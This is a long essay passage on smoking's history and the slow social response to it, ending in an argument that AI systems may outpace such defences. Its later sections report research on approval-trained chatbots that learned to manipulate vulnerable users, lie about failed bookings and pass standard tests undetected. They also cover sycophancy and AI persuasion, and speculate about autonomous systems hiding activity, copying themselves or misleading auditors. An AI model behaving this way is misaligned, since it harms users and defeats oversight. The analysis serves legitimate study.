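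The opposite answer is that people are still addicted and the product has only become less deadly. Norwegian men are almost as likely to use tobacco as they were fifteen years ago. Some new products are also easier to use all day, because they don't produce smoke that bothers other people. In 2015 the American company Juul launched an e-cigarette that used an acid to make high doses of nicotine less harsh. Flue curing had made tobacco smoke less harsh in the 1830s, and both products appealed to people who had never smoked.

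The health argument is stronger for now. Suppose vaping carries a tenth of the risk of smoking. Even if none of the 15% of young American adults who vape would otherwise have smoked, their vaping would do about as much harm as an extra 1.5% of young adults smoking. Smoking in this age group fell by about 13 percentage points between 2014 and 2024, so vaping would prevent as much harm as it causes if it accounted for about an eighth of that fall. If vaping were a third as dangerous as smoking, it would have to account for more than a third of the fall, which is much less certain.

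But this calculation leaves out addiction itself. Someone who has smoked for forty years benefits greatly from switching to vaping, even if they never give up nicotine. For a sixteen-year-old who would never have smoked, though, vaping is a new habit that may be expensive and hard to break, and nobody yet knows what decades of it will do to their lungs.

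## Where the decades went

James Bonsack patented his cigarette machine in 1881, and the American smoking rate did not fall below 10% until 2024. It took nearly 70 years to get convincing evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer, and 14 more for an official US report to publicise that conclusion. After that, it took about 25 years for laws to seriously restrict where people could smoke, and another 35 for smoking to become uncommon. Some of the delay occurred because lung cancer develops slowly and the scientific methods needed to link it to smoking did not yet exist. The rest was due to the industry's resistance, cautious governments and the difficulty of quitting.

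### A disease that took decades to appear

Lung cancer was so rare in 1900 that the medical literature described only about 140 cases, according to Proctor. In 1898 a German medical student, Hermann Rottmann, blamed tobacco dust for lung tumours among tobacco workers. In 1912 Isaac Adler, who wrote the first book on lung cancer, suggested that smoking might be responsible but thought it was too early to be sure.

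He was right to be cautious, because most of the cancers had not appeared yet. *Latency period of lung cancer in relation to tobacco smoking in Korea* estimates that lung cancer appears, on average, about 43 years after men start smoking and about 34 years after women do. American smoking rose steeply only after 1900. At the Korean average, a man who started smoking cigarettes in 1910 would have been diagnosed with lung cancer in 1953. Many people fell ill sooner, and surgeons were seeing more cases by the 1920s, but the full effect was still decades away.

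In 1994 Alan Lopez, Neil Collishaw and Tapani Piha built this delay into a model of how smoking spreads through a country. The model has four stages of 25 years each, according to *Modernisation, smoking and chronic disease*. In the first stage, up to 15% of men smoke, but "death and disease due to smoking are not yet evident" (quoted in *The model multiple*). Men's smoking peaks in the second stage, but their lung cancer deaths don't peak until the third. A government that waits for the deaths before acting will therefore be at least a generation late.

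The model draws mainly on American and British data, so its 25-year stages may not apply everywhere. *Stages of the cigarette epidemic on entering its second century*, by Thun, Peto and colleagues, found that smoking in rich countries has fallen more slowly than the model first predicted. In Korea, national lung cancer rates followed smoking rates by about 15 years. This lag is much shorter than the 43 years for individual men because the 43 years are counted from a smoker's first cigarette.

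The slow rise of lung cancer also left time for other theories about its cause. Doctors suspected tar from new roads, car exhaust, poison gas from the First World War and the influenza pandemic of 1918–19. Some thought lung cancer wasn't becoming more common and doctors were just getting better at finding it. In Britain, cases among men over 45 rose sixfold between 1930 and 1945, according to *Medicine and the Public*. Ernest Kennaway, who studied post-mortem records there, pointed to cigarettes, but his evidence was statistical and had little influence at the time.

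Researchers might have firmly established that smoking causes lung cancer about ten years earlier. In 1939 Franz Hermann Müller, a doctor in Cologne, compared 86 lung cancer patients with a similar number of people without cancer and found far more smokers among the patients. Two researchers in Jena confirmed this in a larger study in 1943. According to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, scientists writing in English rarely cited either study until much later, partly because of the war. But a study of 86 patients would probably not have convinced many governments even in peacetime.

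### How researchers established the cause

Researchers couldn't run the most direct test, which would have been to make a randomly chosen half of a group smoke and wait forty years. They instead used case-control studies, which compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Thun (2005) recounts in *When truth is unwelcome* that five such studies of smoking and lung cancer appeared within nine months in 1950. The two largest were by Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the US, and by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain.

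Smoking was so common that the results could look unimpressive. In Doll and Hill's study, 647 of the 649 men with lung cancer smoked, but so did 622 of the 649 men without it. That is 99.7% compared with 95.8%. The difference is much clearer if we compare the odds of being a smoker in each group:

odds ratio = (647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27) = 14

Because lung cancer is rare, this means that smokers were roughly 14 times as likely to get it as men who didn't smoke. The same calculation gives nearly 7 for Wynder and Graham's study. Neither study reported these numbers, since researchers did not yet have the methods to calculate and interpret them. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* had hesitated to publish a smaller study by Morton Levin, partly because its design was unfamiliar. It accepted Levin's paper after receiving Wynder and Graham's larger one, which a famous surgeon had co-written.

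Thun also thinks doctors resisted the finding because most of them smoked. This may be part of the explanation, but a 1954 survey of Massachusetts doctors suggests it was a fairly small part. According to the U.S. Surgeon General, 63% of the non-smokers and 55% of the smokers surveyed believed that heavy smoking may lead to lung cancer.

Scientists also had reasonable doubts. For example, people with lung cancer might remember their smoking differently from healthy people. Cohort studies avoid this problem by asking people about their smoking first and then waiting to see who falls ill. Doll and Hill followed British doctors, and the American Cancer Society followed about 180,000 older men. By 1954 both studies had confirmed the link. In the American study, heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of non-smokers.

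Animal experiments also suggested that smoking causes cancer. Angel Roffo, an Argentine researcher, had produced tumours on rabbits with tobacco tar in 1931, but critics said he had burned the tobacco at an unrealistic temperature. Wynder and Graham collected tar from a machine that imitated human smoking and painted it on mice for an average of 71 weeks. About half the mice developed tumours.

Some scientists still wanted a randomised trial, or an explanation of exactly how smoke caused cancer. Their standard of proof came partly from infectious diseases, where researchers could look for one germ behind each illness. But smoking contributes to many diseases, and lung cancer has other causes. The 1964 committee therefore judged the evidence by five criteria: whether the link was consistent across studies, whether it was strong, whether it was specific to the disease, whether smoking came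 first, and whether the link fit everything else known about the disease.

By then the main question had been settled for years. Proctor considers the scientific case closed by the end of the 1950s. In 1959 Surgeon General Leroy Burney named smoking as the main cause of the rise in lung cancer, but his statement appeared in a medical journal and got little public attention. Two years earlier he had told Congress that his agency should not "go all out on a campaign". The need for better methods explains perhaps five to nine of the 14 years between the first large studies and the 1964 report. The rest of the delay was mostly because officials did not think it was their job to tell the public.

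### The campaign to create doubt

On 14 December 1953, the heads of six cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. With the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, they planned a joint response to the cancer studies. They published a "Frank Statement" in newspapers across the country, promising to protect public health, and set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Its first scientific head, Clarence Cook Little, was a respected researcher who publicly doubted that smoking caused cancer. The companies paid for research and kept calling for more, which made the question look open long after the evidence had become strong.

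The tobacco companies' own scientists had much less doubt. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for his managers and concluded that it supported a link between smoking and cancer. In 1958 three scientists from British American Tobacco visited the US and found that all but one of the experts they consulted thought the link proven. In 1962 Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, privately called the evidence for the link "overwhelming" and the evidence against it "scant".

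Many smokers accepted the industry's argument. In a 1966 government survey, more than 60% of them agreed that the link with cancer was "not yet proved" because it was "only based on statistics". In 1973 the industry's Tobacco Institute tested one of its publicity films. Before watching it, 74.9% of viewers agreed that smoking caused lung cancer, and afterwards only 57.1% did. The effect may have worn off within days, but the Institute showed the film to hundreds of thousands of people, including high-school students.

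Proctor argues that millions of lives would have been saved if the decline in smoking had begun in 1954 instead of 1964. That is probably right, but the industry was not to blame for the whole ten-year delay. In 1954, when its campaign against the studies had barely started, only 41% of Americans told Gallup they thought smoking was a cause of lung cancer. People who enjoyed smoking and knew many smokers who seemed healthy needed little encouragement to doubt the studies.

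The change in doctors' smoking suggests how the public might have responded with less confusion. In 1960 only a third of doctors agreed that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer. But the share of doctors who smoked fell from 60% in 1949 to 30% in 1964, while smoking among the public hardly fell. Doctors were best placed to judge the evidence, and if they could change that quickly, other Americans would probably have started quitting a few years earlier without the industry's campaign. The industry probably caused a longer delay after 1964, when it used its influence against new laws.

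### Why strong laws took another 25 years

The first federal law after the 1964 report required a mild warning on cigarette packs, but it also helped the companies by barring the Federal Trade Commission from taking new action on cigarette advertising for four years. Federal health officials rejected proposals to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, saying that this was impractical and that the public would not accept it. The agency did not get that power until 2009.

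The American Medical Association opposed warning labels in 1964. Historians think this was partly because it needed the votes of congressmen from tobacco-growing states in its fight against Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection* (Berridge, 2006) notes that the tobacco industry was closer to the government in Britain than in America, and that tobacco was financially important there.

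British companies also offered voluntary agreements on marketing and pack labels. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document written for a major UK-based company showed that the companies knew these agreements didn't work. The companies promoted them anyway to head off binding laws and gain access to ministers.

Besides the industry, public attitudes and gaps in the evidence slowed action. Many people saw smoking as a private choice, and the 1964 report described it as a habit rather than an addiction. The Surgeon General did not formally declare nicotine addictive until 1988. Strict smoke-free laws would have been hard to justify in 1965, because the main evidence about second-hand smoke came in the 1980s. But governments could have raised taxes substantially and banned most cigarette advertising in the 1960s without waiting for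 more science. Meanwhile, worried smokers were switching to filtered and "light" cigarettes, which probably made stronger measures seem less urgent.

Lawsuits did little to speed the decline in smoking until the 1990s. For decades, sick smokers sued the tobacco companies and lost. A New Jersey smoker's lawsuit, filed in 1983, forced the companies to hand over some of their internal documents, and a law firm employee later leaked many more. Between 1993 and 1998, almost every state sued to recover the cost of treating smokers through Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people with low incomes. The companies had usually argued that smokers chose to take the risk, but this defence was weaker against the states, which had paid for the treatment without having made that choice.

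Four states settled separately, and the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998. Under it, the companies agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, end billboard advertising and publish millions of pages of internal records. The agreement also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research (the 1954 research committee, since renamed), the Tobacco Institute and a centre that studied indoor air. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had broken civil racketeering law by deceiving the public. She also banned them from re-creating the three bodies in another form, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

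This came too late to explain why smoking started to fall, since American cigarette consumption per adult had been falling every year since 1973. By 1997, before the settlement, 92% of Americans believed that the companies knew smoking caused cancer. The lawsuits did weaken the industry in Congress, and the companies raised cigarette prices after the settlement. But the states spent much of the money on other things, and only a few ever funded their anti-smoking programmes at the level the CDC recommended.

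### Why smoking falls slowly even when few people start

Suppose nobody ever took up smoking again, and 4% of smokers quit or died each year. After one year 96% of the smokers would be left, after two years 92%, and after n years a fraction 0.96^n. About half would be left after 17 years. A country where 40% of adults smoke would still have a smoking rate of about 20% after 17 years and 10% after 34.

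In practice, some people keep starting. Méndez, Le and Warner (2022), in *Monitoring the Increase in the U.S. Smoking Cessation Rate*, allow for this with an equation:

prevalence after t years = F + (P − F) × e^(−(q + d) × t)

F = s ÷ (q + d)

P is the starting prevalence. Each year, a share q of smokers quit for good and a share d die, and s is the number of new smokers that year as a share of all adults. F is the floor, the prevalence at which new smokers exactly replace those who quit or die.

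Suppose again that 40% of adults smoke and 4% of smokers quit or die each year, but that new smokers now add 0.5% of the adult population annually, close to the American figure of 0.45% for 2002–07. Prevalence then can't fall below 12.5%, the level at which new smokers replace those who quit or die. It takes about 32 years to fall from 40% to 20%, almost twice as long as it would with no new smokers.

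Faster quitting has just as large an effect. Méndez and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of American smokers quit for good each year in 1990–95 and 5.4% (plausibly 3.1% to 7.6%) in 2014–19. Their results imply that another 0.8% die each year, so the number of existing smokers falls by 6.2% a year. At that rate, with the same flow of new smokers, prevalence would fall from 40% to 20% in 16 years instead of 32.

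Addiction therefore slows the decline, but the speed can still change. Nicotine was no less addictive in 2019 than in 1990, yet smokers were quitting at more than twice the rate. Méndez and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that taxes, smoke-free laws, treatment and e-cigarettes may have helped, and that people may find it harder to keep smoking as more of their friends quit.

The equation also explains why a government gets little immediate credit for reducing smoking. Smoking prevalence in the United States fell by 4.4 percentage points between 2013 and 2019. If people had kept starting and quitting at their 2008–13 rates, it would still have fallen by 2.8 points, so 64% of the fall was the delayed result of earlier changes.

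If the 2014–19 rates continued, smoking would fall to 8.3% in 2030 and eventually settle at about 3.5%. The equation gives 10.2% for 2025, but that year's survey found 9.1%, so the decline seems to have sped up again.

### Halving times

If smoking falls by a steady percentage each year, we can work out its halving time from any two surveys:

halving time = years between surveys × ln 2 ÷ ln(first rate ÷ last rate)

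The table applies this to adult smoking rates. The American figure for 2009 comes from *The evolution of age-specific smoking cessation rates in the United States*, and the Brazilian figures come from the SimSmoke simulation.

| Country and years | Fall in prevalence | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| US, 1965–2025 | 42.4% to 9.1% | 27 years |
| US, 1965–2009 | 42.4% to 20.6% | 42 years |
| US, 2009–2025 | 20.6% to 9.1% | 14 years |
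| UK, 2011–2025 | 20.2% to 9.8% | 13 years |
| Brazil, 1989–2010 | 35.4% to 16.8% | 20 years |

Smoking has fallen at almost the same speed in Britain and the US since 2009. Britain's long-run halving time is about half the American one, at 13 years compared with 27, but only the American figure includes the slow early decades. The US survey changed its methods in 2019, so the recent US halving time could be off by a year or two, which is far too little to explain its drop from 42 years to 14.

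### Age limits and generational bans

Laws against selling tobacco to young people work mainly by reducing the number of new smokers, so their effects build up very slowly. In 2005 the town of Needham, Massachusetts, raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. Hawaii became the first state to do so in 2016, and Congress made 21 the national minimum in December 2019.

*US Tobacco 21 Policies and Potential Mortality Reductions by State* (Tam, Crippen and colleagues, 2024) simulated the effects of state laws raising the tobacco sales age to 21. It used an earlier estimate that such a law cuts smoking among people aged 18 to 20 by 34% (range 15% to 53%). People of those ages make up only about 5% of adults, so if 10% of them would otherwise smoke, the law at first lowers the adult smoking rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

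The benefit of the laws grows as young people get older, provided they don't just start smoking later. Tam and colleagues estimate that the laws could prevent 526,000 early deaths by 2100 if states enforce them fully. But even in the states that acted first, such as New York and Massachusetts, the laws would prevent only about 7% of the deaths that smoking would otherwise cause. Almost none of the benefit will show up in death rates for decades.

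The UK's generational ban goes further. Under the Tobacco and Vapes Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, shops may never sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. Adults will still be able to buy vapes, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024). The ban begins on 1 January 2027, the day the oldest people it affects turn 18. Shops already couldn't sell to under-18s, so the ban will change very little at first, then affect one more year group of adults every year.

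Rigley's *Last generation of smokers* reports the government's estimate that the number of smokers aged 14 and over will fall from 5.5 million in 2023 to 0.7 million in 2056, and to fewer than 1,000 by the end of the century. Among people aged 14 to 30, the government estimates that smoking will fall from 11.2% in 2023 to "effectively zero" by 2050.

On this path, the number of smokers halves about every 11 years until 2056, not much faster than the recent British rate of every 13 years. If the number kept halving every 13 years, there would be about 0.95 million smokers in 2056, so most of the projected fall could happen without the ban. The ban should matter more later, because it aims to cut the flow of new smokers to zero. That could prevent smoking from levelling off at a few per cent, as it probably would otherwise.

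The government estimates that the ban will prevent 154,800 deaths in England by 2100. Smoking currently kills about 75,000 people a year across the UK, so that is only about two years of deaths at the current rate. That is still a large benefit for a law that takes nothing away from existing smokers, but the ban will prevent very few smoking deaths in the next few decades.

A measure this slow also has to survive many elections. New Zealand passed a generational ban in December 2022, using the same birth date as the UK. The law would also have closed about nine in ten tobacco outlets and removed nearly all the nicotine from cigarettes. A new government repealed it in February 2024, before any of the three measures took effect. The generational ban got much of the attention, but Ait Ouakrim and colleagues (2023) had estimated that nearly all of the law's health benefit would come from the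 limit on nicotine, because it would lead existing smokers to quit.

### How much of the delay was avoidable

The turnover equation gives a rough minimum for how long the decline in American smoking had to take. If Americans had started and quit at 2014–19 rates from 1965 onwards, prevalence would have fallen from 42.4% to 10% in about 29 years, rather than the 59 it actually took. About half of that time was therefore unavoidable even at modern rates, which depended partly on medicines, e-cigarettes and attitudes that did not exist in 1965.

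Brazil is a fairer comparison because it relied mostly on higher prices and stricter laws. At Brazil's pace, the United States would have reached 10% in about 41 years, around 2006. This suggests stronger laws in the 1960s could have saved nearly two decades. The estimate may be too optimistic, since Brazil started in 1989, when people around the world already knew much more about smoking and were less tolerant of it.

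Countries that start later do not necessarily reduce smoking faster, as the slow progress in the WHO's Western Pacific region shows. They do not need to wait for the evidence, but they still have to pass strong laws and help addicted smokers quit.

The wait before 1950 was unavoidable, apart from perhaps a decade lost when the German studies went unnoticed. Between 1950 and 1964, researchers needed several years to confirm the first findings, but officials could have warned the public by the late 1950s. The slow response after 1964 is the hardest to excuse. Governments had the evidence and the power to tax cigarettes and ban advertising, and the industry worked hard to stop them.

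Acting earlier would have helped mainly by getting smokers to quit, because they benefit decades sooner than teenagers who never start. In the early 1990s, when the evidence was four decades old, only about one in forty American smokers quit for good each year.

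## The case that AI systems will outrun social defences

The history of smoking suggests that a society can reduce the harm of a product designed to exploit its members' drives, but that this can take most of a century. Some AI systems may not allow that much time. The argument for this is a narrower version of Graham's claim that addictive products now arrive faster than customs can form. It has four premises:

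1. Developers tune some AI systems on whether people approve of them or keep using them, so these systems can come to exploit human drives.
2. AI systems change and spread far faster than cigarettes did.
3. Social defences move only as fast as evidence, law and custom.
4. Some of the harm that AI systems could do can't be undone.

If all four are true, defences that take as long as the ones against smoking will come too late.

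The argument covers two kinds of system. Chatbots and companion apps compete for people's time, much as cigarette brands competed for smokers, and any harm builds up gradually across millions of users. Autonomous systems carry out long tasks on their own, and the worry is that one might resist attempts to correct it or shut it down. The cigarette is a fair comparison for chatbots but a poor one for autonomous systems, because they could do harm whether or not anybody enjoyed using them.

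### What training on approval can teach

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text. Developers then adjust the model by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the developers' system scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This is an optimizer, a process that repeatedly changes a product to score higher on some measure. If the score depends on users' thumbs-up ratings, a flattering answer or a convenient lie may score as well as good advice.

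Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by further training a small model, which already had safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other models. These users wanted therapy-like support, help with booking travel, answers to political questions, or advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and violence in users who wanted to hear that, and telling travellers that failed bookings had gone through.

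In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change.

Safeguards helped only partly. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk travellers out of the trip.

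These experiments show that training on approval can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products. All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harm. The models were much smaller than the ones behind popular chatbots.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Something milder happened to a real product about six months later. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

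Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it, then began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

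This is fairly good evidence for the first premise. Users' approval probably helped make the model more flattering and then persuade OpenAI to release it. Philip Morris deliberately used ammonia to strengthen the effect of its cigarettes, whereas OpenAI says it never intended to make the model more flattering. It is unclear how much users' ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

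### What flattery does to users

Sycophancy extends beyond one bad update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time. This comparison may be a little unfair, since the researchers chose only posts where readers had sided against the writer, and a close friend might have taken the writer's side too.

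Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more balanced one. Those who used the flattering model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In a separate experiment, believing that the advice came from an AI rather than a person made no clear difference to people's judgments. A label saying that a chatbot is an AI would therefore probably do little to protect its users.

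Over several weeks, flattery from chatbots has small measured effects on people's social lives. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. By the end, people with a flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people with a neutral chatbot, but they did not spend less time with others.

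Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged them. The flattering chatbot was the most popular, but only 54.6% of participants preferred it.

People may also come to rely on chatbots for support without intending to. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) bases this claim largely on a study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Even this routine use changed where people preferred to turn for support.

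### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

People addicted to a drug often keep craving it after they no longer enjoy it much. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in chatbot users. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make versions ranging from cold and formal to extremely warm and friendly.

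At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Yet people with warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the study they were more interested in future AI companionship. Both differences were about 6 points.

Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. The warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health.

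This could be an early sign of dependence, but it is weak evidence. "Wanting" here meant sadness when a conversation ended, and it rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. People are often sad when something they enjoy ends, even if they aren't addicted to it.

Even a small effect could involve many people, though. Suppose 120 million people, a tenth of ChatGPT's current weekly users, talked regularly to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. If the study's result held for them, about 5 million more people would show the pattern.

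### Conversation has no nicotine

The best objection to comparing chatbots with cigarettes is that chatbots don't deliver an addictive drug. None of the chatbot studies has found dependence anywhere near as strong as smokers' dependence on nicotine.

A survey of young adults supports the objection. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), the typical participant who felt dependent on AI chatbots gave the lowest possible rating to the statement "I find it difficult to control my use of AI chatbots" and to a statement that chatbots had damaged their relationships. But people can misjudge their own habits, and those who have never tried to cut down may not know how hard it would be.

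But a product can be addictive without containing a drug. Some people ruin themselves by gambling. In one respect a chatbot is also closer to a supernormal stimulus than a cigarette is, because a chatbot that is always available, patient and admiring exaggerates things people look for in each other, whereas nicotine bypasses the senses. The lack of nicotine is a good reason to expect most users to keep control of their habit, but some may not.

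### Persuasion

Flattery mainly endangers the person who receives it, but persuasion could also weaken a society's defences, because those defences depend on people judging evidence well. Cigarette companies kept many smokers doubting the link with cancer for years, and persuasive AI could make a similar campaign cheaper and more effective.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, then rated it again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare and could win cash prizes. The debaters raised agreement by about 8 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI raised it by about 13 points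 more.

In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with a professional fundraiser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, while talking with an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, this fell to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuading people with information is less worrying than exploiting their need for approval, but participants were bad at noticing inaccurate claims, which were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

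The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving.

Short-term persuasion this strong predates AI. The Tobacco Institute's 1973 film about smoking shifted its viewers' opinions by about 18 percentage points, although the two studies measured opinion differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

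A campaign could make up for fading effects by talking to people repeatedly. But the participants were paid volunteers, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Few people would give a political campaign that much attention, though they might give it to a chatbot they already use every day.

### How fast AI spreads

Cigarettes reached their American peak about eighty years after Bonsack's machine. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and had 100 million weekly users a year later, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. ChatGPT passed one billion weekly users in August 2026. Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

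ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, according to OpenAI figures reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. About as many people use tobacco worldwide.

AI has therefore spread far faster than cigarettes did, but this comparison exaggerates the danger. Someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe in a week counts as a weekly user, while most smokers smoke many times a day. ChatGPT also spread quickly because people already owned the phones and computers they needed to use it. And useful products can spread as quickly as harmful ones.

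How quickly AI products change may matter more. Cigarette filters, a major change, took most of the 1950s to catch on. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within about a year, and took two days to roll out the one that made the model flatter users.

### Why an AI doubling time is not comparable with a smoking halving time

The best-known measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" calculated by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It is how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a time horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12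 hours, though the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours.

The share of Americans who smoke has recently been halving about every 14 years. AI's time horizon measures something different, the length of the software tasks a model can handle. If it doubles every seven months, that is 24 times as fast as smoking is halving, but this doesn't show that AI moves 24 times as fast as society's defences, because a model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily any harder to stop using.

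Even if better models were more persuasive, their persuasiveness might not grow at the same rate as their time horizon. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon made a model one point more persuasive. A 16-fold increase, from one hour to 16, would then make it only four points more persuasive.

A halving time also isn't a measure of how quickly a society can respond, because it leaves out the years before the defences exist. A better comparison would start with the total delay:

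delay = time to notice the harm + time to agree on a response + time for the response to work

A defence comes too late if, by the time it arrives, the damage is permanent or the product has changed so much that the defence no longer works. For cigarettes, it took nearly 70 years from Bonsack's patent just to notice the harm. For the GPT-4o update, the whole delay was less than a week. Nobody knows how long the delay would be for a habit of AI use that does its damage slowly.

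Researchers also disagree about how fast AI is improving. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a METR study of Anthropic's internal data found that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such measures overstate AI's abilities because they leave out the messiness of real work. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google suggesting that the tasks AI can handle there are much shorter than the forecasts imply.

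Both could be right, since a model can improve quickly on tidy tasks and slowly on messy ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

### Whether gains in appeal run out

The second premise matters most if each new version of an AI product has a stronger hold on people than the last. But Kirk and colleagues found that engagement and attachment peaked with a moderately warm chatbot, while the warmest version put people off. With addictive drugs, larger doses usually cause more dependence. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations mostly made no difference.

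Persuasion may have a similar limit. Raising the number of claims per conversation from about 12 to 37 made AI about 4 points more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so another 4 points would require tripling the number again, to more than 110. In a 14-minute conversation, that is about one claim every eight seconds, more than most people could take in.

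These limits make a runaway increase in appeal less likely, but products could still be getting more appealing. By Kirk and colleagues' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was still a little less warm than the version people liked best, and models were getting warmer each year. An optimizer would tend to settle near that preferred level rather than go past it. Developers could then look for gains in traits that nobody has yet tested carefully, such as voice, humour or the timing of messages.

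### How quickly defences can move

Evidence about AI has come much faster than evidence about cigarettes did. Cheng and colleagues released their findings on sycophancy in October 2025, less than six months after the GPT-4o update, and published them in a journal in March 2026. Flattery can change someone's judgment in a single conversation, so researchers can measure its effect the same day rather than waiting decades as they did for lung cancer.

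But eleven months is still a long time in this industry. At the rate OpenAI updated GPT-4o in its first year, a company could release four or five major updates between an incident and a published study of it. A regulator who waited for the study would have good evidence about a product that had since changed. The study would still be useful if later versions had the same fault, but someone would have to test them to find out.

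Slow harms are a bigger problem. It will take many years to find out whether children who confide in chatbots grow up with fewer close friends, and more money or computing power won't shorten that time. The experiments on sycophancy and warmth lasted three or four weeks. For slow harms, the third premise seems right about evidence but less convincing about law and custom, because companies and governments can act on early warnings before the evidence is complete.

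### Harm that can't be undone

Smoking has killed millions of Americans, but the country could still act in 1965, and again in 1998, to protect everyone else. The fourth premise requires a stronger kind of irreversibility, where people cannot correct a failure later.

Chatbots don't clearly meet that standard. Cheng and colleagues cite cases that link sycophantic AI to self-harm and suicide, which can't be undone for the people involved and their families. Acting late would lead to more deaths and more unhappiness, as it did with smoking, but companies could still fix their products and governments could still restrict them.

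A defence that arrived late might not work against an autonomous system that could resist correction by hiding what it was doing, copying itself to other computers or misleading the people checking it. Some evidence about chatbots makes this more plausible. The model that Williams and colleagues trained to manipulate users still looked normal on standard tests, and Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI with the wrong goals could persuade its human auditors. But neither study shows a system resisting correction.

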